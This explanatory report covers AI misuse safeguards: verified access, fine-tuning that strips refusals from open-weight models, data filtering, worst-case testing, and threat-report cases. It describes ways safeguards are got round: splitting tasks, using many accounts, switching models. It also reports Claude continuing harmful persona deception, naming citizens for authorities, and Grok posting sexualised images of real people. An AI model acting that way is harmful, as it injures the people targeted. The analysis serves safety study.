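Another response has been to block less. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards would intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, partly because the model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to Opus models. Some security professionals do these tasks routinely, and developers' main way of giving them access is to check who the user is.

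### Verified access

Verification gives the developer evidence that is harder to fake than a typed claim. Suppose a vetting process admits 90% of legitimate applicants and 5% of misusers. If one applicant in 1,000 is a misuser, about one in 18,000 of those admitted will be. The developer can then relax its classifiers for this group with much less risk than for the general public. Campbell and colleagues similarly say that models should be able to take explicit, auditable authorization into account.

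Anthropic's programme for security workers began with one level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026, it changed to three levels and added Mythos models. The table summarises the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
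| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other offensive tools | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

Some things remain forbidden at every level, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent. Verified users may still face refusals and blocks on work their level allows, because Anthropic has not finished refining the safeguards. Approval for security work doesn't relax the biology safeguards.

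Anthropic has a separate program for scientists, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. It had enrolled the first participants by late August and now offers vetted life scientists Mythos 5.2 with safeguards suited to professional research. The program allows the work that Fable 5 blocked, such as drug development, but only for scientists the company accepts.

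OpenAI has a similar system, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it started in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added higher levels for users who provide more evidence that they are defenders. Individuals can verify themselves, and companies can request access for a team. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions that lets vetted defenders look for bugs, study malware and reverse engineer attacks. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a program open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI concedes there that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

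### The price of verification

Even a two-day wait for approval is very long during a break-in, so verified access mainly helps those who apply before they need it. A small organisation may not discover that its model refuses forensic work until an attack is under way. Penetration testers wait longer, and approval to use Claude on their own company's systems doesn't cover clients' systems. A testing firm needs separate approval for each service it sells, and the target for that approval is about a week. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for security products whose customers can prompt the model directly.

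Applicants also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires individuals to show a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. It normally stores data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse, although organisations already exempt from this storage can stay exempt for internal work. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also checks government ID. Since September, individual members have had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to the standard level of access. There is a reason for these demands, since a stolen account with relaxed safeguards would be very useful to an attacker, but they may be too much for a researcher who investigates governments or works under a pseudonym.

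The rules also exclude people who may be legitimate. An independent penetration tester can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access because individuals qualify only for the defensive level. A small testing firm must be at least a year old, have two certified testers and show evidence of recent work, unless it has a recognised accreditation, a recent credit for finding a vulnerability or similar proof. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations, so a foreign hospital or laboratory could not use it, whatever its credentials.

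Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. By early June, after two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted access, Anthropic had expanded access to Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments. A security company with access may find flaws and build products that its competitors can't. The US government also takes part in the review for Specialized Access, which may reassure Americans more than people in other countries.

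## Open-weight models, whose safety training users can remove

If Anthropic or OpenAI turns someone down for verified access, that person can download an open-weight model instead. Nobody checks who they are, and the developer can't see what they do with their copy.

Most of the safeguards covered so far depend on the company running the model. Classifiers check requests on the company's computers, monitoring uses its records, and a ban closes an account. A downloaded model runs without these safeguards unless the user installs them. The model still has its own training, but anyone who has the weights can change that.

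Users can remove refusals with only modest further training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) cites work by Lermen and Rogers-Smith in which several Llama 2 chat models and a Mixtral model refused every unsafe instruction before the extra training and only about 1% afterwards. People also publish "uncensored" versions of popular models, so someone who wants to misuse one may not have to train anything. For an open-weight model, the refusal rate therefore matters less than what the model can do once it stops refusing and how much more dangerous someone could make it.

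### Losing safety by accident

Many people fine-tune a model only to make it better at their own work, such as answering a firm's customers. To test how this affects safety, Fraser and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 general questions and answers from one of two public collections, Dolly and Alpaca, after leaving out anything related to safety. Each run made five passes through the data. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which determine chance details such as the order of the examples. They then gave the models the 440 unsafe instructions in the SORRY-Bench test, and another model judged whether each answer gave substantial help.

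Every model fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests after training than before, whichever dataset it was trained on. Further passes through the data either increased the number again or left it at the higher level.

To find out why, the researchers kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with answers Llama had written. Training on these did much less damage, and one pass through the Dolly questions even made the model slightly safer. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from answers that differ from what the model would have written, not from the training process itself. The study covered 150 saved versions of the models.

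The researchers had enough versions to see how much the results also varied by chance. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. The two differed only in the random seed and the sampling of answers. Because answers are sampled partly at random, even a single model got different scores when the researchers repeated the test. When one fine-tuned Llama model was asked twice to write something cruel about Asian students, one answer scolded the user and the other insulted the students. If a researcher trains one model, tests it once and finds that a new defence reduces harm by five points, the reduction may be due to chance.

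The share of requests fulfilled is also a poor measure of how bad the answers are. Asked for insults for a relative at Easter dinner, a fine-tuned Llama model replied with a harmless remark about the economy, and the judge counted it as fulfilling the request. On hate speech, Mistral's answers became more toxic after training, while Llama's hardly did.

When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, by contrast, the model fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than before, although some of its remaining harmful answers were worse. According to its logs, OpenAI evaluated each new model before letting the customer use it. The company also flagged the researchers' account because of some of the test prompts. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either.

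### Why a little training is enough

Each word of a model's answer depends on the words before it. If an answer begins with an apology and "I can't", the most likely continuation is a refusal, even from a base model that has had no safety training. Qi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that safety training can therefore make a model refuse by changing only the first few words of its answer, and they found that most of the change was in those words. The model could still produce much of what it would otherwise have written.

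This helps explain why refusals are so easy to lose. If a small shift in how the model's answers begin is enough to undo them, further training doesn't have to teach it anything about weapons or fraud. This also fits Kim and Kim's finding that a fixed opening phrase causes much of the over-refusal in small models. In both cases, the model has learned how to start an answer more thoroughly than it has learned to judge the request.

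Qi and colleagues made a model more robust by training it to return to a refusal partway through an answer. But in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its refusals.

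### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Developers could try to keep later training from disturbing whatever makes a model refuse. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) look for it in the model's internal activity, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmful requests tend to move the point in a few directions associated with refusing. As Asif and Amiri fine-tuned models in the usual way, harmful requests moved the point less and less in those directions, and the directions also shifted.

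Their method first records the refusal directions of the original model. It then leaves the model's parameters alone and trains small added modules that edit the internal activity. The training minimises

task loss + λ × (size of the edit along the refusal directions)²

The task loss is low when the model does the new job well. The penalty applies only to edits along the refusal directions, so the modules can still make any other change that helps with the task. The person training the model chooses λ, which sets the penalty's strength.

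The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack success rates are ranges over three sets of harmful prompts. Accuracy was measured on the subject of the training, except in the last row, where it was measured on school mathematics.

| Training data | Attack success, usual method | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, usual method | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34–39% | 4–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
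| Medical questions | 33–38% | 4–5% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 35–40% | 5–6% | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Ten harmful examples | 69–75% | 1–2% | 76.0% | 67.0% |

For ordinary training data, a loss of about two points of accuracy comes with a drop of roughly 30 points in the rate of successful attacks. This trade-off is much better than in most of the experiments with extra safety data.

Some of the gain might come from editing internal activity instead of parameters, so Asif and Amiri also varied λ alone. Attacks succeeded 41% of the time with λ at zero, 12% at 0.1, and 7% at 0.5, which was the same rate as before fine-tuning. Usefulness fell by about one point at 0.1 and about three points at 0.5.

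RefusalGuard lets a well-meaning firm avoid the accident that Fraser and colleagues describe. It doesn't stop someone who has the weights and wants to misuse the model, because that person can set λ to zero or train the model in the usual way. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's own computers could apply the method to every customer, so it is more useful against misuse of closed models than of open ones.

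### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned something dangerous, nobody can uncover it by removing refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. They searched every document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology and flagged those containing two or more. More than 90% had fewer than two and were kept. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, they used a classifier in the last stage of training to check the flagged documents and restore those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

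They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest of the four options, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no clear loss on unrelated subjects.

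The more important test was whether someone could put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, and the protection still held up well. Earlier protections, which developers add after pretraining, generally fail within a few hundred steps. One of them is circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous biology.

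Even so, 10,000 steps of retraining is not much in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can do that can probably run more steps. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part is getting the text. Creating the WMDP tests and their data cost over $200,000, and producing truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. If they are right, filtering mostly stops people who lack expert help. It would do less to stop a state weapons programme, which already has experts, but such a programme also needs the model less.

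A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages used together. They note that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. But a novice may need the model to explain the document.

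Filtering also works poorly for behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter or a fraudulent email. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove them, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime almost anywhere.

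Legitimate users lose the knowledge too. A vaccine researcher who downloads a filtered model can't request access to the virology it lacks. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest training without the knowledge and letting only trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it.

Moonshot filtered cyber-related data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model is still good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated networks. Without an unfiltered Kimi for comparison, it is hard to tell how much ability the filter removed.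 But hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, so a filter that keeps that skill probably can't work as well for hacking as O'Brien and colleagues' filtering did for biology.

Partly filtering the training data may do little to limit a model's capabilities, even in biology. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half. The model still did as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such cut and was about equally capable in general. Presumably, most of the facts still appeared in the remaining documents.

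### Testing the worst case before release

That comparison comes from Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers had usually judged an open model's risk by how often the released version refused, but a determined misuser won't use that version. OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release. They assumed an attacker with expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

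The researchers first trained the model to comply, which reduced its refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general tests. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions.

The biology results show that refusals can hide much of what a model can do. On a set of written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the version meant for release scored zero because it always refused. The maliciously trained version scored higher than human experts, who got about 20%, but it was worse than they were at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In OpenAI's own tests, it beat a non-refusing version of o3 on only one measure, by one point. On four outside tests by SecureBio, it was about level with o3. It was usually the best of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin.

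Malicious training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. On simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the maliciously trained model fell short of "High" capability, and OpenAI released the weights. In biology, a model with "High" capability could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

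This kind of test is the most relevant evidence a developer can have before such a decision, but it doesn't make the model any safer. Testers also have to anticipate what attackers will do for years afterwards, possibly with methods that don't exist yet. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data or better software around the model could have raised its scores.

Comparing each release with the open models that already exist can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, even as the best freely available model goes from harmless to dangerous in a couple of years. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend judging the absolute risk as well.

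### US government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese open-weight models with their refusal training intact. In 2025, it found security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models. Its newer tests suggest that the models refuse many openly malicious requests but help with the same kind of work when the user doesn't state a malicious purpose.

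CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compares the Chinese model with DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and several American models. CAISI gave the models 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, all clearly malicious or unauthorised. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing working exploits but had no openly malicious framing. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

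Later that month, CAISI and the UK institute tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, but its lack of ability limited what it achieved. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It did not run its own code on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. No one was defending the simulated network, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

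Penetration testers also need help with exploits, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, so a model that gives such help hasn't clearly failed. The comparison is also uneven, as in the Safety Index, because the American models ran with classifiers and the Chinese models didn't. The bigger limitation for assessing misuse is that CAISI did not remove the models' refusals. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easy the models are to misuse.

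### Do open models cap the value of closed models' safeguards?

A misuser who can't get help from Claude or ChatGPT can use the best open-weight model without its refusals. So even perfect safeguards on a closed model can only take away the advantage that it has over that open model. If p is a misuser's chance of success, then

greatest possible benefit of the safeguards = p(with the unprotected closed model) − p(with the best open model)

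Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misuser's chance of success is 10% with the closed model, 6% with the open one and 1% with neither. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would reduce that chance by nine points if there were no open model, but by only four if the open model is available. Once an open model is as capable as the closed one, safeguards on the closed model don't reduce the chance at all for a misuser who can switch.

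How much this matters depends on how far behind the open models are. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that they trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. AISI estimated in July that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and thinks it has stayed about the same since then.

Claude Fable 5 gives a concrete example. When Anthropic released it in June 2026, its classifiers withheld most of Mythos 5's hacking ability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 on the institute's simulated networks, in November. Even if nobody had ever got past Fable 5's classifiers, they would have kept that level of ability from the public for only about five months. (The two models may be further apart on other tasks, such as writing exploits for a browser.)

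The gap also limits the benefit of strengthening safeguards that are already strong. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, safeguards reduce harm by delaying people. But a novice who would need eight months to break a model's safeguards can instead wait five months for an open model, or only two if they start three months after the first model's release. Once breaking the safeguards takes longer than waiting, making them harder to break doesn't further delay anyone willing to wait.

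This limits the safeguards but doesn't make them pointless, because the closed models keep improving too. If the gap stays at about six months, safeguards on the newest models still provide the UK institute's "adaptation buffer" for about that long. How much this time helps depends on the danger. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks of learning about it, so a head start of several months could be very useful, at least for organisations that install their updates. Preparing for a new biological threat takes much longer, so five months would be little help. However, filtering seems to work better for biology than for hacking, so open developers who used it could keep the gap in biology wider.

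The argument also assumes that misusers can easily switch to open-weight models, and many may not. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters, which take up about three terabytes at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A misuser would have to rent a lot of specialised hardware or use a hosting company, which could run its own classifiers and ban customers. Even the state-sponsored groups that Bianco describes switched only after AI companies banned them. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable, so the gap is wider for people without much money.

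If the argument holds even partly, the developers of the best open-weight models strongly influence how much protection other developers' safeguards provide. Moonshot says it aims not to extend the frontier of hacking ability, but a model just behind that frontier would still shorten the time for which closed models' safeguards matter. Governments may start to restrict such models. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover the weights of general models, the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity could widen again.

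## Misuse of deployed models: Claude threat reports and Grok's image tool

Tests measure what an attacker could get from a model, but only evidence from real misuse can show whether refusals change what misusers achieve. The most detailed records of such misuse come from the companies whose models people misused. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. For several, it mentions both what Claude refused to do and what Claude did anyway.

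### Three operations that Claude partly refused

An Iranian operator used free Claude accounts, spread over 16 one-person organisations, to build spyware aimed at people inside Iran. When the operator asked for something openly malicious, Claude refused nine times out of ten. The safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into smaller tasks. The operator built several fake login pages, tools for copying people's mailboxes, and a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. Anthropic saw the operator build and test these tools but saw no use of Claude for live attacks. It banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

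A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers on three weapons programmes, including a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but Claude still helped write and tune guidance software. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the group through its own investigations into suspected weapons work, banned the accounts and shared its findings with governments and companies. By then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude, so the ban couldn't undo all the help Claude had given.

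In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce propaganda for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner reportedly founded in 2017. Claude turned pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts and posts. It also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which staff to fire. The operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used anonymous sources instead. Anthropic learned of the operation from the All Eyes on Wagner project, a group of outside investigators. It then removed the account and set up automated detection for similar activity.

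The refusals seem to have mattered most in the radio case, where they may have kept particular people from being arrested, though the everyday propaganda continued. The Iranian operator probably lost little more than some time. The Yemeni case is harder to judge, because the effect depends on whether the blocked requests were for the difficult parts of the work or for parts the group could do itself.

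In all three cases, Claude was better at refusing openly harmful requests than at refusing other work that served the same purpose. Similarly, it refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two Iranian units that built systems to monitor their own population, but it wrote much of their surveillance software. CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2.

Refusals of openly harmful requests don't always hold either. A user with links to a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but later produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control.

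### Harmless-looking parts

A spyware project needs a login page, file storage and a program that runs when the computer starts, but so do many ordinary software projects. A model that judged each request correctly would help with all of them, because each is legitimate on its own. More refusal training can't solve this if nothing in the request reveals its purpose.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and write tender documents for goods with both military and civilian uses. Each request seemed mundane, and anyone who read only a request for a quote would have had no reason to refuse it. But the manager also used Claude to write briefings for a superior that openly described how to evade European trade controls. Read alongside those briefings, the other requests looked like part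 of the evasion.

In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio had told the users that everyone on the apps was human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed how the studio made money from the deception. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm to a seriously ill or distressed user in its written reasoning but carried on anyway. Those few were failures of the model's training, since Claude had the information it needed, which it mostly lacked in the other exchanges.

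Monitoring whole accounts helps because a company can combine signs that mean little individually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a million users, that 100 of them are misusers and that everyone makes 200 requests. A classifier flags 5% of the misusers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. Misusers then receive about 1,000 flags and other people about two million, so blocking every flagged request would mostly block ordinary users. But a misuser collects ten flags on average and an ordinary user only two. If the flags are independent and the company investigates every account with at least ten, it will investigate about 95 accounts, about 55 of which belong to misusers.

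Real flags aren't independent, so a penetration tester might easily collect dozens. That is one reason to have people investigate before the company bans anyone. The method also misses 45 of the 100 misusers in this example, and it works only after the model has answered many of their requests.

A misuser can also weaken account-level monitoring by using more accounts. If one of the misusers above divided the 200 requests among 16 accounts, each account would collect 0.6 flags on average, and almost certainly none would reach ten. The company would first have to link the accounts. Anthropic does this partly by looking for shared infrastructure, and it eventually connected the Iranian operator's 16 organisations.

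The opposite problem occurs when one account contains several people's activity. One French-speaking hacker attacked European political parties for a month using stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. The hacker's requests were mixed with the legitimate owners' requests. Another account belonged to a reseller and carried traffic from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country.

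Blocks on single requests and account-level monitoring can also support each other. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. The block prompted an investigation, which uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

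### Grok's image tool

Misusing Grok took much less effort. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with an account on X, Musk's social network. On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering photos with Grok. Users flooded the chatbot with requests to undress real women and children, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

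Two groups estimated how many such images there were. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the period as nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, looked at a slightly longer period. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, so the estimate is

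(12,995 ÷ 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

or about 190 a minute. It includes men and children as well as women.

For a random sample of this size, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images. Classification is a larger source of uncertainty. If the AI-assisted analysis put the sexualised share five percentage points too high, the total would be about 230,000 too high. CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images of children is less precise because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction.

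The two estimates are close where they overlap. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of the images in CCDH's estimate showed women, or about 180,000 a day, compared with 200,000 a day in the Times estimate.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, but those users could still ask for the same pictures. On 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people, probably through a filter or another control in X's product. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app was apparently still undressing real people after X had restricted the feature. If xAI had retrained the underlying model to refuse, the app would probably have improved too. The episode is therefore better evidence about product controls and filters than about refusal training.

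It also provides little evidence of how well those controls worked. CCDH's count stops on about the day of the first restriction (The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* gives the last day as 8 January), so it provides a baseline but no later figure for comparison. Even a later fall would have been difficult to attribute to the restrictions, because the feature was no longer new and the worldwide outrage may have put some users off. The estimates also leave out how many requests Grok refused, so they can't be used to calculate an attack success rate.

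The numbers do show how much misuse can follow when a tool makes it easy. Nobody needed a jailbreak that took experts hours to find. Many of the users were probably acting on impulse and would have given up if Grok had refused. Even a weak safeguard might be enough to stop someone who would spend only a minute on a cruel joke.

Grok's uplift came partly from distribution. Someone determined to make such a picture could have used other software, but Grok also published the image on a network where the person in it might have friends and colleagues.

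### Misuse that never reaches a report

Threat reports leave out two large groups of people: misusers the company never detected and, usually, people who gave up after one refusal. Omitting the first group makes safeguards look better than they are, while omitting the second makes them look worse. Nobody knows which group is larger. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that number depends on how hard the company looked as well as on how much misuse there was.

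Anthropic also chose its published cases because they were notable and new, and describes them as untypical. They overrepresent persistent people with large projects, who are the hardest to stop by refusing single requests. The share of these cases in which a misuser got around a refusal therefore can't be used to estimate the share among all misusers.

None of the operations has a control group, so the Iranian operator's tools can't be compared with what the same person would have built if Claude had refused nothing or everything. Comparisons over time don't help, because attackers and safeguards change together. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company had detected that September. A year later, Anthropic found the same highly automated way of working among criminals and lone hackers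 as well as state groups. It had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime, but models had also improved, and anyone could download software for running such attacks.

Anthropic found no misuse of Claude Fable or Mythos in this period except for one case of unauthorised copying, but it found many cases involving models with lighter safeguards. This is encouraging and fits with Fable's safeguards working, but a lower rate of misuse isn't the only possible explanation. Fable 5 came out in June and was suspended for over two weeks, so it was on sale for only about 65 of the roughly 270 days the report covers. Long-running projects had also started on older models.

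A misuser can also get what they want from a model and do little harm with it. Most of the influence operations that Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine audience, even when Claude had written a great deal for them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian operation in which one ChatGPT prompt produced seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them, each on a different account. The most successful had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since the tweets came from the same prompt, the difference in reach probably had much more to do with the accounts than with the text. If ChatGPT had refused to write the tweets, the operation could easily have replaced them.

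### Moving to another model

A refusal prevents even less if the misuser can get the same help elsewhere. The platform for life scientists did this by design, sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and began sending biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this rerouting. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

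Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, tried to collect Claude Fable's answers to hacking problems as training data for its own model. Fable's safeguards degraded the results so much that Zhipu gave up. Its employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. They didn't need an open-weight model with its safety training removed. The case is unusually direct evidence that safeguards affect what people do, and that one company's strong safeguards can send them to another company.

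Switching models can still leave people with less help. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's stronger models have classifiers that block this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it on two of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model would have given. Of all the cases in the report, this is the best evidence that a safeguard reduced what someone achieved. It depends on the company's own estimate, though, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant any harm.

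OpenAI found that a covert influence campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, but it isn't clear whether one of them helped plan the campaign or people planned it themselves.

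The campaign achieved very little. None of the videos OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had more than four views by late November. ChatGPT's refusal may have made the plan worse, but the user's own description suggests that the campaign failed because social media companies removed almost 200 of its accounts within the first few days.

People who misuse AI sometimes use several models because different models suit different jobs, as legitimate businesses do, rather than because one refused them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that a growing number of the misusers it banned seemed to be combining models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group that used ChatGPT to improve phishing software that it wanted to run on DeepSeek. It also reports that OpenAI had banned an actor that Anthropic had also caught. The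 dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models to edit pictures and suggest short replies. Still, someone who already has accounts with three companies can switch models after a refusal much faster than someone with one.

Google's evidence is mostly about how misusers get access to models, not whether they switch models after a refusal. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes misusers who use a succession of accounts, and middlemen, to reach leading models anonymously. This effort suggests that freely available models don't serve them equally well. Google also found criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and has high confidence that they used AI to develop it, though probably not Google's Gemini. Nothing shows that they had tried Gemini first, so the case is better evidence that a developer can't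 see all AI misuse in its own records than that misusers switch models after a refusal.

Some misusers stay with a model that refuses part of what they want. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two operations, both probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American technology policy. One also asked for personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying, which ChatGPT refused to write. The other asked ChatGPT to design a system to monitor public opinion. It gave general advice about storing data but no ideas for collecting it, much like a safe completion. The operators could have used Chinese open-weight models, and had to evade OpenAI's block on users in China to use ChatGPT. OpenAI couldn't determine why they preferred it. Because they used ChatGPT, OpenAI could see what they were doing and ban them.
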